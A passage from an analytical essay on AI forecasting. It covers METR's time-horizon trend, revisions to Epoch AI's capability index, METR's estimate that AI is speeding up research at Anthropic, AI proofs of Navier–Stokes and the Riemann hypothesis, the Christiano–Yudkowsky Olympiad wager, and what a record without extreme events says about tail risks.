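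The lengths of these horizons are less certain than their doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis allowing for error in the human times. An error as large as the usual difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, up or down. Counting the attempts in which people failed would raise horizons by 28 to 47%. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same number doesn't affect the doubling time. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, the human times for those tasks would be too short and the longest horizons too low, which could change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test for this.

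A bigger doubt is whether the trend carries over to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the trend with data that OpenAI and Google have published on their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, the horizon implied by METR's trend was 33 times as long as OpenAI's in-house figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant ratio would not affect the growth rate, but Naam also finds that OpenAI's in-house horizon grew much more slowly than the trend from June to October. He reconstructed the METR figures from ECI scores rather than measuring those models, and four months is a short period. Still, the result agrees with METR's own tests of judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are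 Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that even the two models at the top of the ECI fell short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

The rate of progress probably changed most on tasks where programs can check the answers. Forecasts of benchmark scores should use the new rate, but forecasts of how much work AI will take over should also account for tasks whose answers programs can't check.

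### Claude Fable 5.2 and the revised index

The straight line for reasoning models still fit well through August 2026. Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 in June, half a point above the line. No later model in Epoch AI's September table scored higher, and by mid-August the line had risen 2 points above the record. The public scores showed no sign of another acceleration.

On 4 November Epoch AI changed how it calculates the index, so scores from before and after the change are not comparable. Álvarez and Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, explain that the new method gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. A week later Epoch AI reported a record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, above the trend that reasoning models had followed before GPT-6 Astra. The September line passes 168 in the same week,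 but the difference can't be treated as a jump because part of it may come from the new method.

Even in the new version, the top scores should be interpreted with care. Tim H (2026) points out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the log-odds of 100% are infinite, so a perfect score has to be counted as something slightly lower. Counting it as 99% gives log-odds of 4.6, and counting it as 99.9% gives 6.9. The strongest models have the most perfect scores, so this choice could affect them more than others. A single record above the trend, like o1-mini's in September 2024, also isn't enough to show whether the rate has changed.

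### METR's estimate for Anthropic

The evidence for a second acceleration comes mostly from METR's study of one company, Anthropic. METR staff spent eleven weeks there, from August to October 2026, studying internal data and holding about fifteen interviews. They estimated that the rate of progress at the company on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. That period includes the first year of reasoning models, so the doubling would come on top of much of the earlier acceleration.

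Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that the two estimates may differ because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

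METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI's help with research. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses the redactions and adds that much of that evidence was open to several interpretations.

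The data could also show a one-time jump instead of a faster rate of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors), accepts that the public models alone fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, with progress otherwise at the old pace. He thinks the unreleased models in METR's chart rule this out. A pseudonymous forum user, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the chart and found that it fits a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. This combination is quite plausible, since reasoning models also brought both a jump and a faster rate. It would mean that part of METR's doubling came from the jump and won't repeat next year.

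Most forecasters had expected less. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, had recorded a forecast less than three months earlier. Lifland and colleagues calculate that METR's figures imply a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone, and even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Their forecast would have missed by much less if the true figure were at the low end of what METR considers plausible.

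Doubling the pace of progress takes far more than doubling the work of each researcher, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. Let c be the growth from additional training compute and s the growth from better software. If c stays the same while total growth doubles, software has to supply

2(c + s) − c = 2s + c

which is 2 + c/s times as much as before. If compute and software had contributed equally, software must improve three times as fast, and if software had contributed twice as much as compute, two and a half times. Cotra uses a range of two to three. She then assumes that software progress depends equally on researchers' labour and on computing for experiments, so that it grows with the square root of each. With no extra computing, labour must rise by the square of the speed-up, which is four to nine times. Researchers also use up the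 easy ideas sooner, so her rough estimate is ten. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

Staff may be overestimating, and the square-root rule is a convenient assumption. But if the estimate is even roughly right, the change would have appeared earlier and more strongly in researchers' productivity than it did in benchmark scores.

The AI Futures Project responded by moving its forecasts much earlier. It counts AI researchers as superhuman once a company would rather have only them than a team of the best human researchers without AI. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish member, gave this a 50% chance before 2029. By November every author expected it in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. The METR report was their biggest single reason. Extending the recent rate in a straight line gives July or September 2027. Their full model gives February, counting only runs where AI's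 speed-up reaches 1.7 times by November 2026. If they also require a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the dates move later, because the speed-up in those runs typically grows more slowly.

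## Mathematics in 2025 and 2026: results years ahead of forecast

In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed more than a thousand AI researchers who had published at leading conferences. Todd reports that their median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. An OpenAI system solved such a problem 21 months after the survey. Mathematics suits reasoning models because programs can check the answers, and some of the largest recorded forecasting errors, measured in years, come from this field.

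### From the Olympiad to the Riemann hypothesis

Systems from OpenAI and Google reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025. Olympiad problems are hard, but somebody already knows the solutions. FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of original problems, is closer to research, because a typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days. Each still has a definite answer that a program can check. The best score rose from 2% in late 2024 to about 40% at the end of 2025 and, according to Todd, 94% by September 2026.

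The last two scores aren't fully comparable. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes an update on 12 June 2026 that corrected or removed 42% of the problems because of errors, leaving 338. If the accepted answer to a problem is wrong, a model that solves it correctly gets no credit. If every error had been of this kind, a perfect model would have scored 58% on the old set, and a score of 40% would have meant solving about 70% of the error-free problems. The rise from 40% to 94% is 3.2 log-odds units, while a rise from 70% to 94% is 1.9. So the correction could account for up to two-fifths of the apparent gain in 2026, though probably less, since some errors may not have affected the answer.

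On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the six Millennium Prize Problems that were still open. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and for about 90 years mathematicians had not known whether smooth motion in three dimensions can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) shows that it can. Up to 10,000 AI agents running on an unreleased model produced the proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). OpenAI also had the proof checked in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every logical step.

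The proof covers fluids pushed by a smooth external force. The case without a force is still open, as Aaronson notes in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026). But the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, poses the problem in four versions, and OpenAI's system established the two that amount to a disproof, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). The institute has not awarded the prize. Its conditions include publication, a wait of at least two years and broad acceptance by mathematicians (Naru News, *What are the Millennium Prize Problems*, 2026). The institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, keeps these conditions and defends the slow pace. OpenAI says it won't claim the money.

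On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on several hundred open problems. The mathematician Olle Häggström called that day arguably the most earth-shattering in the history of mathematics. In *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, Häggström (2026) explains that six weeks later he had to consider whether 20 November deserved that description instead.

That day, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, gives the best possible bounds on how many prime numbers there are up to a given size. Alpöge's proof is 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after volunteers had confirmed that the code compiles, proves exactly the right statement,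 and is accepted by several independent checking programs. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist, ran his own checks on all 175,187 files and found no errors.

Mathematicians will take longer to understand the proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide for human readers, but this draft still relies on thirteen statements that it does not prove outright. We can now check forecasts of when someone would prove the hypothesis, but not yet forecasts of when mathematicians would understand why it is true.

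### How far off the forecasts were

| Milestone | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 94% on FrontierMath | About spring 2030, on a line through Todd's forecasts | September 2026 |
| A problem of Millennium Prize rank | About 2054 (AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |
| A problem of Millennium Prize rank | 7% chance by December 2027 (Todd) | September 2026 |
| Papers fit for a top mathematics journal | At most 25% by 2030 (Daniel Litt, a mathematician, March 2025) | Litt conceded in August 2026 |
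| The Riemann hypothesis | 2040s (Metaculus, July 2026) | November 2026 |
| The Riemann hypothesis | 2050 (Terence Tao, a mathematician, about October 2026) | November 2026 |
| The Riemann hypothesis | 2035 (Metaculus, November 2026) | November 2026 |

In his forecasts for the LEAP panel, Todd expected a FrontierMath score of 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, and he was more optimistic than most panelists. OpenAI had already reported about 25% with o3 in December 2024. Going from 25% to 32% in two years would have been a gain of about 0.3 log-odds units, and models gained about twice that in 2025 alone.

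This looks like forecaster error. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that by October 2025, models had collectively solved 57% of the problems at least once. Such counts overstate what any single model can do, as with SWE-bench Verified, but this one was another sign that 32% was a low target for the end of 2026.

The 2054 estimate needs more care. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the organisers send most questions to a random 5 to 50% of respondents and that wording which seems unimportant can change the answers. It recommends treating the forecasts as rough estimates. A miss of 28 years also sounds worse than it is. A median of 2054 is compatible with some chance of a much earlier solution, and if that chance is the same every year, the probability of a solution within t years is

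1 − 2^(−t/m)

where m is the number of years to the median. With m at about 29.5, the researchers' median implies a 4% chance within 21 months and a 7% chance by the end of 2027. The second figure equals Todd's, although he is known for expecting rapid progress. (He forecast later and so had less time left, which makes him slightly more optimistic.) People whose dates differ by decades may therefore nearly agree about the next three years. They still gave a low probability to something that happened, but the error was closer to that of an ordinary bad forecast than the dates suggest.

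Almost nobody forecast the results in mathematics. Todd says that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who did, and that the AI critic Gary Marcus dismissed Schmidt's July 2025 prediction as "pure fantasy". Todd's own estimate of 7% was low because he hadn't expected models to master FrontierMath so fast and thought there might be a large gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas.

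In March 2025 Litt bet the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu that AI models would not, by 2030, independently write number theory papers as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* gives the stakes as $750 from Litt against $250 from Besiroglu. At those odds Litt would break even if AI had a 25% chance of succeeding, so he presumably thought the chance was lower. He conceded in August 2026, after OpenAI published ten new results. The *Annals* had not accepted any AI-written paper, but he expected one very soon. His concession was therefore a forecast, though the events of the next four months support it.

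Whether AI "solved" the Riemann hypothesis depends on how the question is worded. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a contrast between the months of expert-guided work behind that proof and OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. The number theorist who blogs as Persiflage supposes, in *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), that Alpöge's success comes partly from skill with AI and partly from better models and more computing. Navier–Stokes is a better fit for a forecast about AI working alone, but not a perfect one, since Aaronson notes that the solution built on an approach by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

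### How steady gains produce a sudden first

A benchmark has hundreds of questions of varying difficulty, so scores usually rise as models improve. A famous problem is one question. If its difficulty is b, a model's ability is θ, and ability grows by r a year, the model reaches the problem's level after about

t = (b − θ) / r

years. Until then the public record shows only that the problem is unsolved, whether the best model is close or hopelessly far away.

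Suppose a problem is 60 points beyond today's best model and ability has been rising by 3 points a year. Extending that trend gives a forecast of 20 years. But if the rate doubles to 6 points a year after two years, the first two years contribute 6 points and the remaining 54 take nine years, so a model solves the problem after 11 years.

| Course of progress | Points gained after 3 years | Years until the problem falls |
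|---|---|---|
| 3 points a year throughout | 9 | 20 |
| Rate doubles once, after 2 years | 12 | 11 |
| Rate doubles every 2 years | 12 | 6¾ |

A year after the first doubling, ability is only 3 points above the forecast. On a noisy index that could easily be chance, yet the expected date of the solution has moved nine years closer. Nobody can yet tell whether this is the only doubling or the first of several, and the two cases lead to dates more than four years apart. The general speed-up that came with reasoning models would have brought every distant date closer in the same way, including dates for problems that no model had come close to solving.

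The formula's b is also unknown, because nobody can measure it for an unsolved problem. An early solution may therefore mean that AI improved faster than expected or that the problem was easier than it looked. Häggström regards the second explanation as mostly an excuse. He cites a reply by Nate Soares, who writes about AI risk, that if even the Riemann hypothesis was easier than expected, finding much more efficient AI algorithms may be too. But the second explanation is reasonable for this one missed forecast, and the early date alone can't rule it out.

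Repeated attempts make the first success even more sudden. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 tries scores almost nothing on a benchmark, but it can still solve an open problem, because one correct proof is enough if someone can pick it out from the failures. If a laboratory makes 10,000 independent attempts and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one proof is 1 − (1 − p)^10,000. This is about 1% when p is one in a million, 10% when p is one in 100,000, and 63% when p is one in 10,000. Two tenfold improvements in p can therefore make a proof likely while barely changing a benchmark score. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI's agents exchanged millions of messages as they worked, but the effect doesn't require full independence.

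Lean can pick out a correct proof from thousands of long, plausible and mostly wrong arguments that mathematicians would otherwise have to read. It also expands the supply of training problems. Developers need to know the answers in advance to train a model on questions like those in FrontierMath, but Lean can check an attempted proof of a theorem that nobody has proved before. This narrows the gap Todd had expected between known answers and new ideas. Some gap remains because a model still has to find a proof at least occasionally before training can reinforce what worked.

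A model can also reach a milestone with a narrower ability than the milestone was meant to test. Litt had assumed that a model able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them. He now thinks the models' good work covers a small part of what mathematicians do, and that their enormous knowledge makes up for human skills they still lack. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result raises a similar doubt, because the company tried all six open problems and announced a solution to only one.

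The doubt is weaker for the Riemann hypothesis. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned about the dangers of AI, argues in a post quoted by Mowshowitz that people had named this problem in advance, for decades, as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. That answers the charge that AI companies picked whichever famous problem turned out to be easy, but it doesn't settle how broad the models' abilities are.

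### What the laboratories knew

Both Millennium results came from models that outsiders could not use. OpenAI had been training its model only since late August and considered it significantly better at mathematics than GPT-6 Astra, its public model.

However, the companies kept the finished proofs to themselves for only a few days. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem on 5 September, three days before the announcement. Alpöge's published timeline of the Riemann proof, which Mowshowitz summarises, starts on 6 October with OpenAI's public announcement of a result called the Stepanov determinant. It ends on 16 November with the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a stronger statement about a family of similar functions. The result became public four days later.

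In mid-November, then, forecasters lacked a decisive fact that they could not have extrapolated. In July, when the Metaculus forecast was still in the 2040s, there was no proof to hide, and the first result in Alpöge's timeline was three months away. Secrecy explains most of the November miss but little of the July one, apart from whatever the laboratories already knew about their next models.

A public hint had come in August, when Anthropic announced that a research version of Claude, asked to resolve the Riemann hypothesis, had failed but had produced a new result on a related question. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* reported that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week earlier. That was a fair description of the mathematics, but it was more useful for forecasters to know that a laboratory had tried an unreleased model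 on the problem and obtained original number theory.

Insiders were surprised too. "We didn't expect it to solve any," the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said of the attempt on the six problems, according to The Pioneer. That attempt included the Riemann hypothesis but produced no announced proof of it. Someone with full access to OpenAI's results in early September might reasonably have concluded that a proof was still some way off, yet the hypothesis was resolved eleven weeks later.

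OpenAI made the attempt because of a rumour. Its researchers heard on 1 September that two Millennium problems had been solved, and they launched their agents that day, according to the company's account quoted in Willison (2026), *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. OpenAI later connected the rumour with Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. The two had worked on closely related problems for almost a year, with help from both companies' models, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI's model had trained on the drafts they had put into its coding tool. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, but that it can't rule out that de-identified usage data contributed to its models.

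Willison wonders whether news that a solution exists is now enough to make laboratories spend millions of dollars on computing. He estimates that OpenAI's attempt on all the problems cost $15 million, based on the public price of GPT-6 Astra because the internal model has no public price. If so, breakthroughs will tend to arrive in clusters, because each rumour changes which problems laboratories assign to their agents. Several breakthroughs within three months would then be weaker evidence of a steady new pace than the same number of unrelated results.

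### Claude's 0.05% and the P versus NP market

Claude badly underestimated the chance of a proof. In an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, it gave an effort of this kind a 0.05% chance of succeeding within a 40-day window, and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. The Metaculus median of 2035 was nine years too late, but even that implies a chance of about 0.8% for any 40 days if the probability is spread evenly over time, which is above Claude's 0.5% threshold. However, Metaculus forecasters were predicting a proof by anybody, not just by an effort of this kind.

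Claude recognised afterwards that its biggest error was not treating the question itself as evidence. People rarely ask for the chance that a particular project will prove the Riemann hypothesis in a particular 40 days, and they are much more likely to ask if something has happened. Suppose the question is 100 times as likely to be asked when a proof exists or is close as when it isn't. Odds of 1 to 2,000 then become 100 to 2,000, or about 5%. The factor of 100 is invented, but it shows why 0.05% was not a defensible answer, even though a sceptical one would still have been. Human forecasters face the same problem whenever a contest organiser writes a question about a result that insiders already expect.

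Then traders moved sharply in the other direction on P versus NP, another Millennium problem, which is whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. In about a week, the real-money price of a resolution before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%, which means the odds rose by a factor of at least 19. To justify that rise, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have to be at least 19 times as likely if P versus NP is resolved before 2028 as if it isn't. That seems too high, given how different the two problems are.

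Mowshowitz calls the move an overreaction, partly because he thinks 5% was already too low. He has no strong view on the new price for 2028. He objects more to the other prices: he thinks the 16% chance that traders gave to a verified solution within 37 days is too high, and the prices for 2029 and later are too low. The 37-day price does fit badly with the 2028 price. A 16% chance every 37 days would compound to about 85% by the start of 2028, but traders give only a little over 50% by then. They must think an immediate proof is unusually likely, perhaps because they suspect that a laboratory already has one. That suspicion is not unreasonable after November, but none of the deadlines for these forecasts has passed yet.

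### The Christiano–Yudkowsky wager

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects AI progress to be mostly continuous, while Yudkowsky expects jumps. To test these theories, they looked in November 2021 for a prediction on which they disagreed, and settled on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records that Christiano gave this a probability of less than 8% and Yudkowsky more than 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at any of the four contests from 2022 to 2025. Metaculus forecasters at the time put the chance of gold by 2025 at about 8%, with a median date of 2039, and the XPT's experts gave a similar probability the next year.

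Some of the wager's terms were loose. In a comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market about the wager, Christiano explained that they had sometimes said "by the end of 2025" and sometimes "before the 2025 contest". His first estimate had been below 4%, and he doubled it after looking at real problems and medal thresholds. Yudkowsky had also set aside a rule, borrowed from an existing challenge, that the AI must be open-source. Christiano still confirmed that the market should resolve to yes.

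They had agreed to keep score instead of betting money. If two people give probabilities p and q to an event that then happens, the second gains log₂(q/p) bits of credit over the first. Christiano had given 8% and Yudkowsky 16%, so Yudkowsky gained exactly 1 bit. Without a gold medal, Christiano would have gained log₂(0.92/0.84), or about an eighth of a bit. An observer who had trusted the two men equally would now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano, if this were the only evidence and their guesses fully represented their theories. One reader thought this update was far too large for a question neither man had studied for long, and Christiano largely agreed.

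Christiano had written down beforehand what he would conclude if he lost. He would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to something like 40%, and of a very rapid takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. He would also take the loss as a sign that his error bars were too narrow. By his own standard, the result is evidence against his general view of AI as well as his understanding of Olympiads.

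But he also said in advance that a gold medal would be weak evidence about extrapolation, because theorem proving had almost no trend to extrapolate. It would also be weak evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, the claim he cares about more, because few people had invested in theorem proving. These caveats fit what happened with Go and MATH, where scores jumped once a strong team started working on them.

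The details of the result are also compatible with his view. An AI had reached silver-medal standard in July 2024, a year before gold, which is the kind of intermediate step that someone who expects continuous progress would predict. The gold-level systems of 2025 solved five of the six problems but failed on the last, so AI did not solve the hardest problem, which he had given a 4% chance. He had said that a gold medal without the hardest problems would shift his view in the same direction as one with them, but by less.

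Yudkowsky can answer that he gave the event twice the probability and that the believers in gradual progress were the ones surprised. During the original discussion, he worried that Christiano's view was too flexible to be proved wrong. If theorem proving suddenly advanced, Christiano could say that earlier models had been small and somebody had merely built a bigger one. The results of 2026 make that worry more pressing, because at least two leading companies were spending heavily on mathematics by then, so low investment is a poor explanation for the Riemann proof. Believers in gradual progress can still cite the climb in FrontierMath scores, and their theory predicts sudden firsts once ability passes a threshold. Both theories therefore allow for the proof, so it can't show which is right.

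A fairer test would have included events that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he too could lose heavily. He and Christiano looked for such events but found no clear disagreement that would be settled in time. Yudkowsky replied that he had named several outcomes more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including the world economy doubling within a four-year period before AI ends the world.

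## What ordinary surprises can tell us about extreme outcomes

Christiano and Yudkowsky could settle their bet because the Olympiad is held and graded every year. The outcomes that worry people most have no such record. *The AI Risk Spectrum* calls a risk catastrophic if it would affect about a tenth of the world's population, and existential if humanity could never recover its full potential. AI has caused nothing on either scale, so evidence about such events has to come from smaller ones. How useful that evidence is depends on whether an extreme outcome would be a foreseeable trend, a black swan or a dragon king.

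### Testing the three descriptions

If extreme outcomes continue visible trends, most surprises should be forecaster error and should shrink as people learn to follow the trend. Broad measures of AI mostly fit this pattern. GPT-3's loss followed a published curve, and the LEAP panel's forecasts of time horizons were below a simple extrapolation even when the panel made them. The gap between expected and actual progress was also narrower in the AI Digest survey than in Steinhardt's first contest, although the later forecasters were enthusiasts. But GPT-3's arithmetic, AlphaFold 2 and the first reasoning models departed from any trend that people could reasonably have drawn beforehand. All of these examples also concern ability, and forecasters have no earlier data points on catastrophic harm from AI to extrapolate from.

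Sornette interprets Taleb's black swans as events that come from the same power law as smaller ones and give no special warning, so the record before a black swan should look ordinary. Taleb (2008) adds in *The Fourth Quadrant* that most histories of variables prone to black swans contain none. The AI record fits this description, but so would almost any record without an extreme event, which makes the description hard to test.

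The absence of very large jumps in AI capability counts only against power laws with the heaviest tails. Seven well-known advances (Deep Rybka 3, AlexNet, AlphaGo, the two AlphaFold systems, GPT-3 and o1) were roughly one to six years ahead of trend on reasonable baselines. Under a power law, the share of jumps above one year that also exceed x years is x^(−μ). With μ = 1, a tenth of them exceed ten years, and there is a 48% chance that none of seven jumps would be that large. With μ = 0.5, nearly a third exceed ten years, and the chance falls to 7%. People remember these seven because they were large, so there were probably smaller jumps too, which makes the absence of a ten-year jump slightly stronger evidence against heavy tails.

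A dragon king should be far larger than the other events and have its own mechanism. No AI jump fits that description. In AI Impacts' wider history, ten robust jumps exceeded a century of progress and only five fell between ten years and a century, whereas a power law with μ = 1 would give about nine jumps in the smaller range for each one above a century. This pattern suggests a separate class of very large jumps, but it may also reflect how the jumps were selected. AI Impacts went looking for large jumps, and its test for robustness excluded 48 others. Sornette and Ouillon (2012), in *Dragon-kings*, pass on a warning that searching for dragon kings can itself introduce a bias. Chance can also produce a single event much larger than the rest. Among events drawn from a power law, the largest is at least r times the size of the next with probability r^(−μ), so a gap of at least tenfold appears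 10% of the time when μ = 1.

The crashes Sornette studies come from feedback that makes growth faster than exponential, and AI systems that speed up AI research are a feedback of this kind. If this feedback were strengthening, we would expect faster progress at Anthropic and a shorter doubling time for time horizons, which is roughly what METR reports. But a single lasting increase in the rate of progress would produce much the same data for a few years.

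Sornette and Ouillon list other warning signs, including slower recovery from disturbances, larger fluctuations and closer coordination between distant parts of a system. Slower recovery makes little sense as a warning sign for benchmark scores, which have no normal level to return to. It might appear in systems that AI could disrupt, for instance if software companies took longer and longer to fix newly found flaws. Even then there would be false alarms. In childbirth, one of Sornette and Ouillon's examples, contractions may be a sign of labour or may be false labour.

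Papers that apply these ideas to AI use them more loosely. *Position* (2025), a paper on AI safety that builds on Taleb, argues that black swans are inevitable in complex AI systems. It defines these as cases where a plan that looks nearly optimal in the system's model of the world has a very different value in reality. Such errors may well be inevitable, but most would be far less serious than a global catastrophe. *A Black Swan Hypothesis* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) argues that black swans can also occur in an unchanging world, because people misjudge how likely or how harmful an event is. This fits the many AI surprises in which forecasters were wrong even though the trend continued.

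In the interview *Dragon Kings, AI and the Opportunity Hidden Inside Uncertainty*, Sornette applies his idea of dragon kings to AI. He describes three: a stock market crash, a later payoff from the infrastructure that investors overbuilt, and a change in humanity's place once people are no longer the most intelligent beings on the planet. He says he would bet any amount on the crash but gives no date. He expects a "singularity" around 2050, give or take twenty years, and regards it as an acceleration rather than a catastrophe. *AI Boom Nearing Its End?* reports Taleb's remarks to Bloomberg in February 2026, which also concern fragile share prices. Neither man forecasts a catastrophe in these comments.

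### How little a quiet record proves

None of the seven advances reaches AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. That is less reassuring than it sounds, because people haven't been watching for long. If such a jump has a chance q of occurring in any year, and the years are independent, the chance of n years without one is (1 − q)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on q:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

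The first of Steinhardt's forecasting contests opened five years ago, and AlexNet appeared 14 years ago.

| Years without a jump | Upper bound on the yearly chance |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 14 | 19% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 298 | 1% |

Fourteen years without an event are therefore compatible with an annual chance of almost one in five. Taleb has a similar rule of thumb that one needs perhaps 3,000 days of data to establish the frequency of an event that happens once in 1,000 days. At that rate, the chance of seeing no event in 3,000 days is 5%.

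A record without jumps is even less useful for telling small probabilities apart. The chance of seeing no jump in 14 years is 87% if the yearly chance of one is 1%, and 98.6% if it is 0.1%. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely should raise their probability for the lower one only from 50% to 53%.

The bound also assumes that the chance stays the same from year to year. In Taleb's best-known counterexample, a farmer feeds a turkey for 1,000 days and then slaughters it. By the formula, the turkey could be 95% confident after those 1,000 days that its daily risk was below 0.3%. Taleb also tells of a friend who bought subprime loans because 30 years of history seemed to show that the trade was safe. Even if the yearly risk had been constant, 30 good years would have supported 95% confidence only that it was below 9.5%.

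Suppose instead that the chance of a large jump in AI doubles every year and has now reached 20%, up from 10% last year and 5% the year before. There would still be a 65% chance of fourteen years without a jump, yet next year's chance would be 40%, twice the upper bound. These numbers are invented, but conditions in AI have clearly changed. Spending has grown, developers train models in new ways, and AI now does part of the research. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, 2020) makes the same objection about pandemics. Global travel has changed how diseases spread, so the intervals between past pandemics are a poor guide to the present risk.

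Another reason the record is useless for estimating the risk of human extinction is that anyone able to look back will find that extinction hasn't happened, whatever the risk was.

### What missed forecasts imply about 1% forecasts

Superforecasters in the XPT gave probabilities of 2.3%, 7.2%, 9.3% and 20.1% to four AI results, and all four happened. If their low probabilities for AI are generally too low, a forecast of 1% should probably be higher too, by an amount that depends on why the earlier forecasts were too low.

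One simple correction multiplies the odds by a constant k:

p′ = kp / (1 − p + kp)

Multiplying the odds by k = 10 raises a 1% forecast to 9.2%. To decide how far to trust this correction, we can compare two hypotheses: that the superforecasters are well calibrated, and that their odds on fast AI progress are ten times too low. We start with a 10% probability that they are biased in this way and update it on the four results. The corrected forecast is then the average of 1% and 9.2%, weighted by the updated probabilities of the two hypotheses.

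| How the four misses are related | Chance of all four if calibrated | Chance if odds are ten times too low | Updated belief in the bias | Corrected 1% forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.003% | 3.0% | 99% | 9.1% |
| One shared cause | 2.3% | 19% | 48% | 4.9% |

If the misses are independent, they are overwhelming evidence of bias. If one burst of progress in language models caused all of them, they count as little more than one surprise, and the correction shrinks by just over half. The truth is probably somewhere in between. The starting belief and the factor of ten are also arbitrary. All four unlikely results happened, so an even larger factor would fit them better, and they can't determine its size. A proper estimate would also have to include unlikely results that didn't happen, such as an AI solving the hardest Olympiad problem, which Christiano gave a 4% chance.

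Three of the four forecasts were above 7%, so the correction also extends a pattern into a range with hardly any data. Testing forecasts of 1% takes many questions. Even with 100 independent questions, if the forecasts were right, there would be a 37% chance that none of the events happened. If the true probability of each were 3%, that chance would still be 5%. One unresolved question that will test such a forecast is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning roughly AI that can do most valuable work as well as people. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The full correction would raise the superforecasters' figure almost exactly to the experts', but this is only one question, and its answer depends on one man's judgement.

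All four misses were about speed, so they are poor grounds for multiplying every 1% forecast by ten, including forecasts of disaster. The same tournament included questions about many unlikely events outside AI that didn't happen, and raising those forecasts tenfold would have made them less accurate.

If a catastrophe requires some new ability, its probability by a given date is

P(ability by then) × P(catastrophe by then, given the ability)

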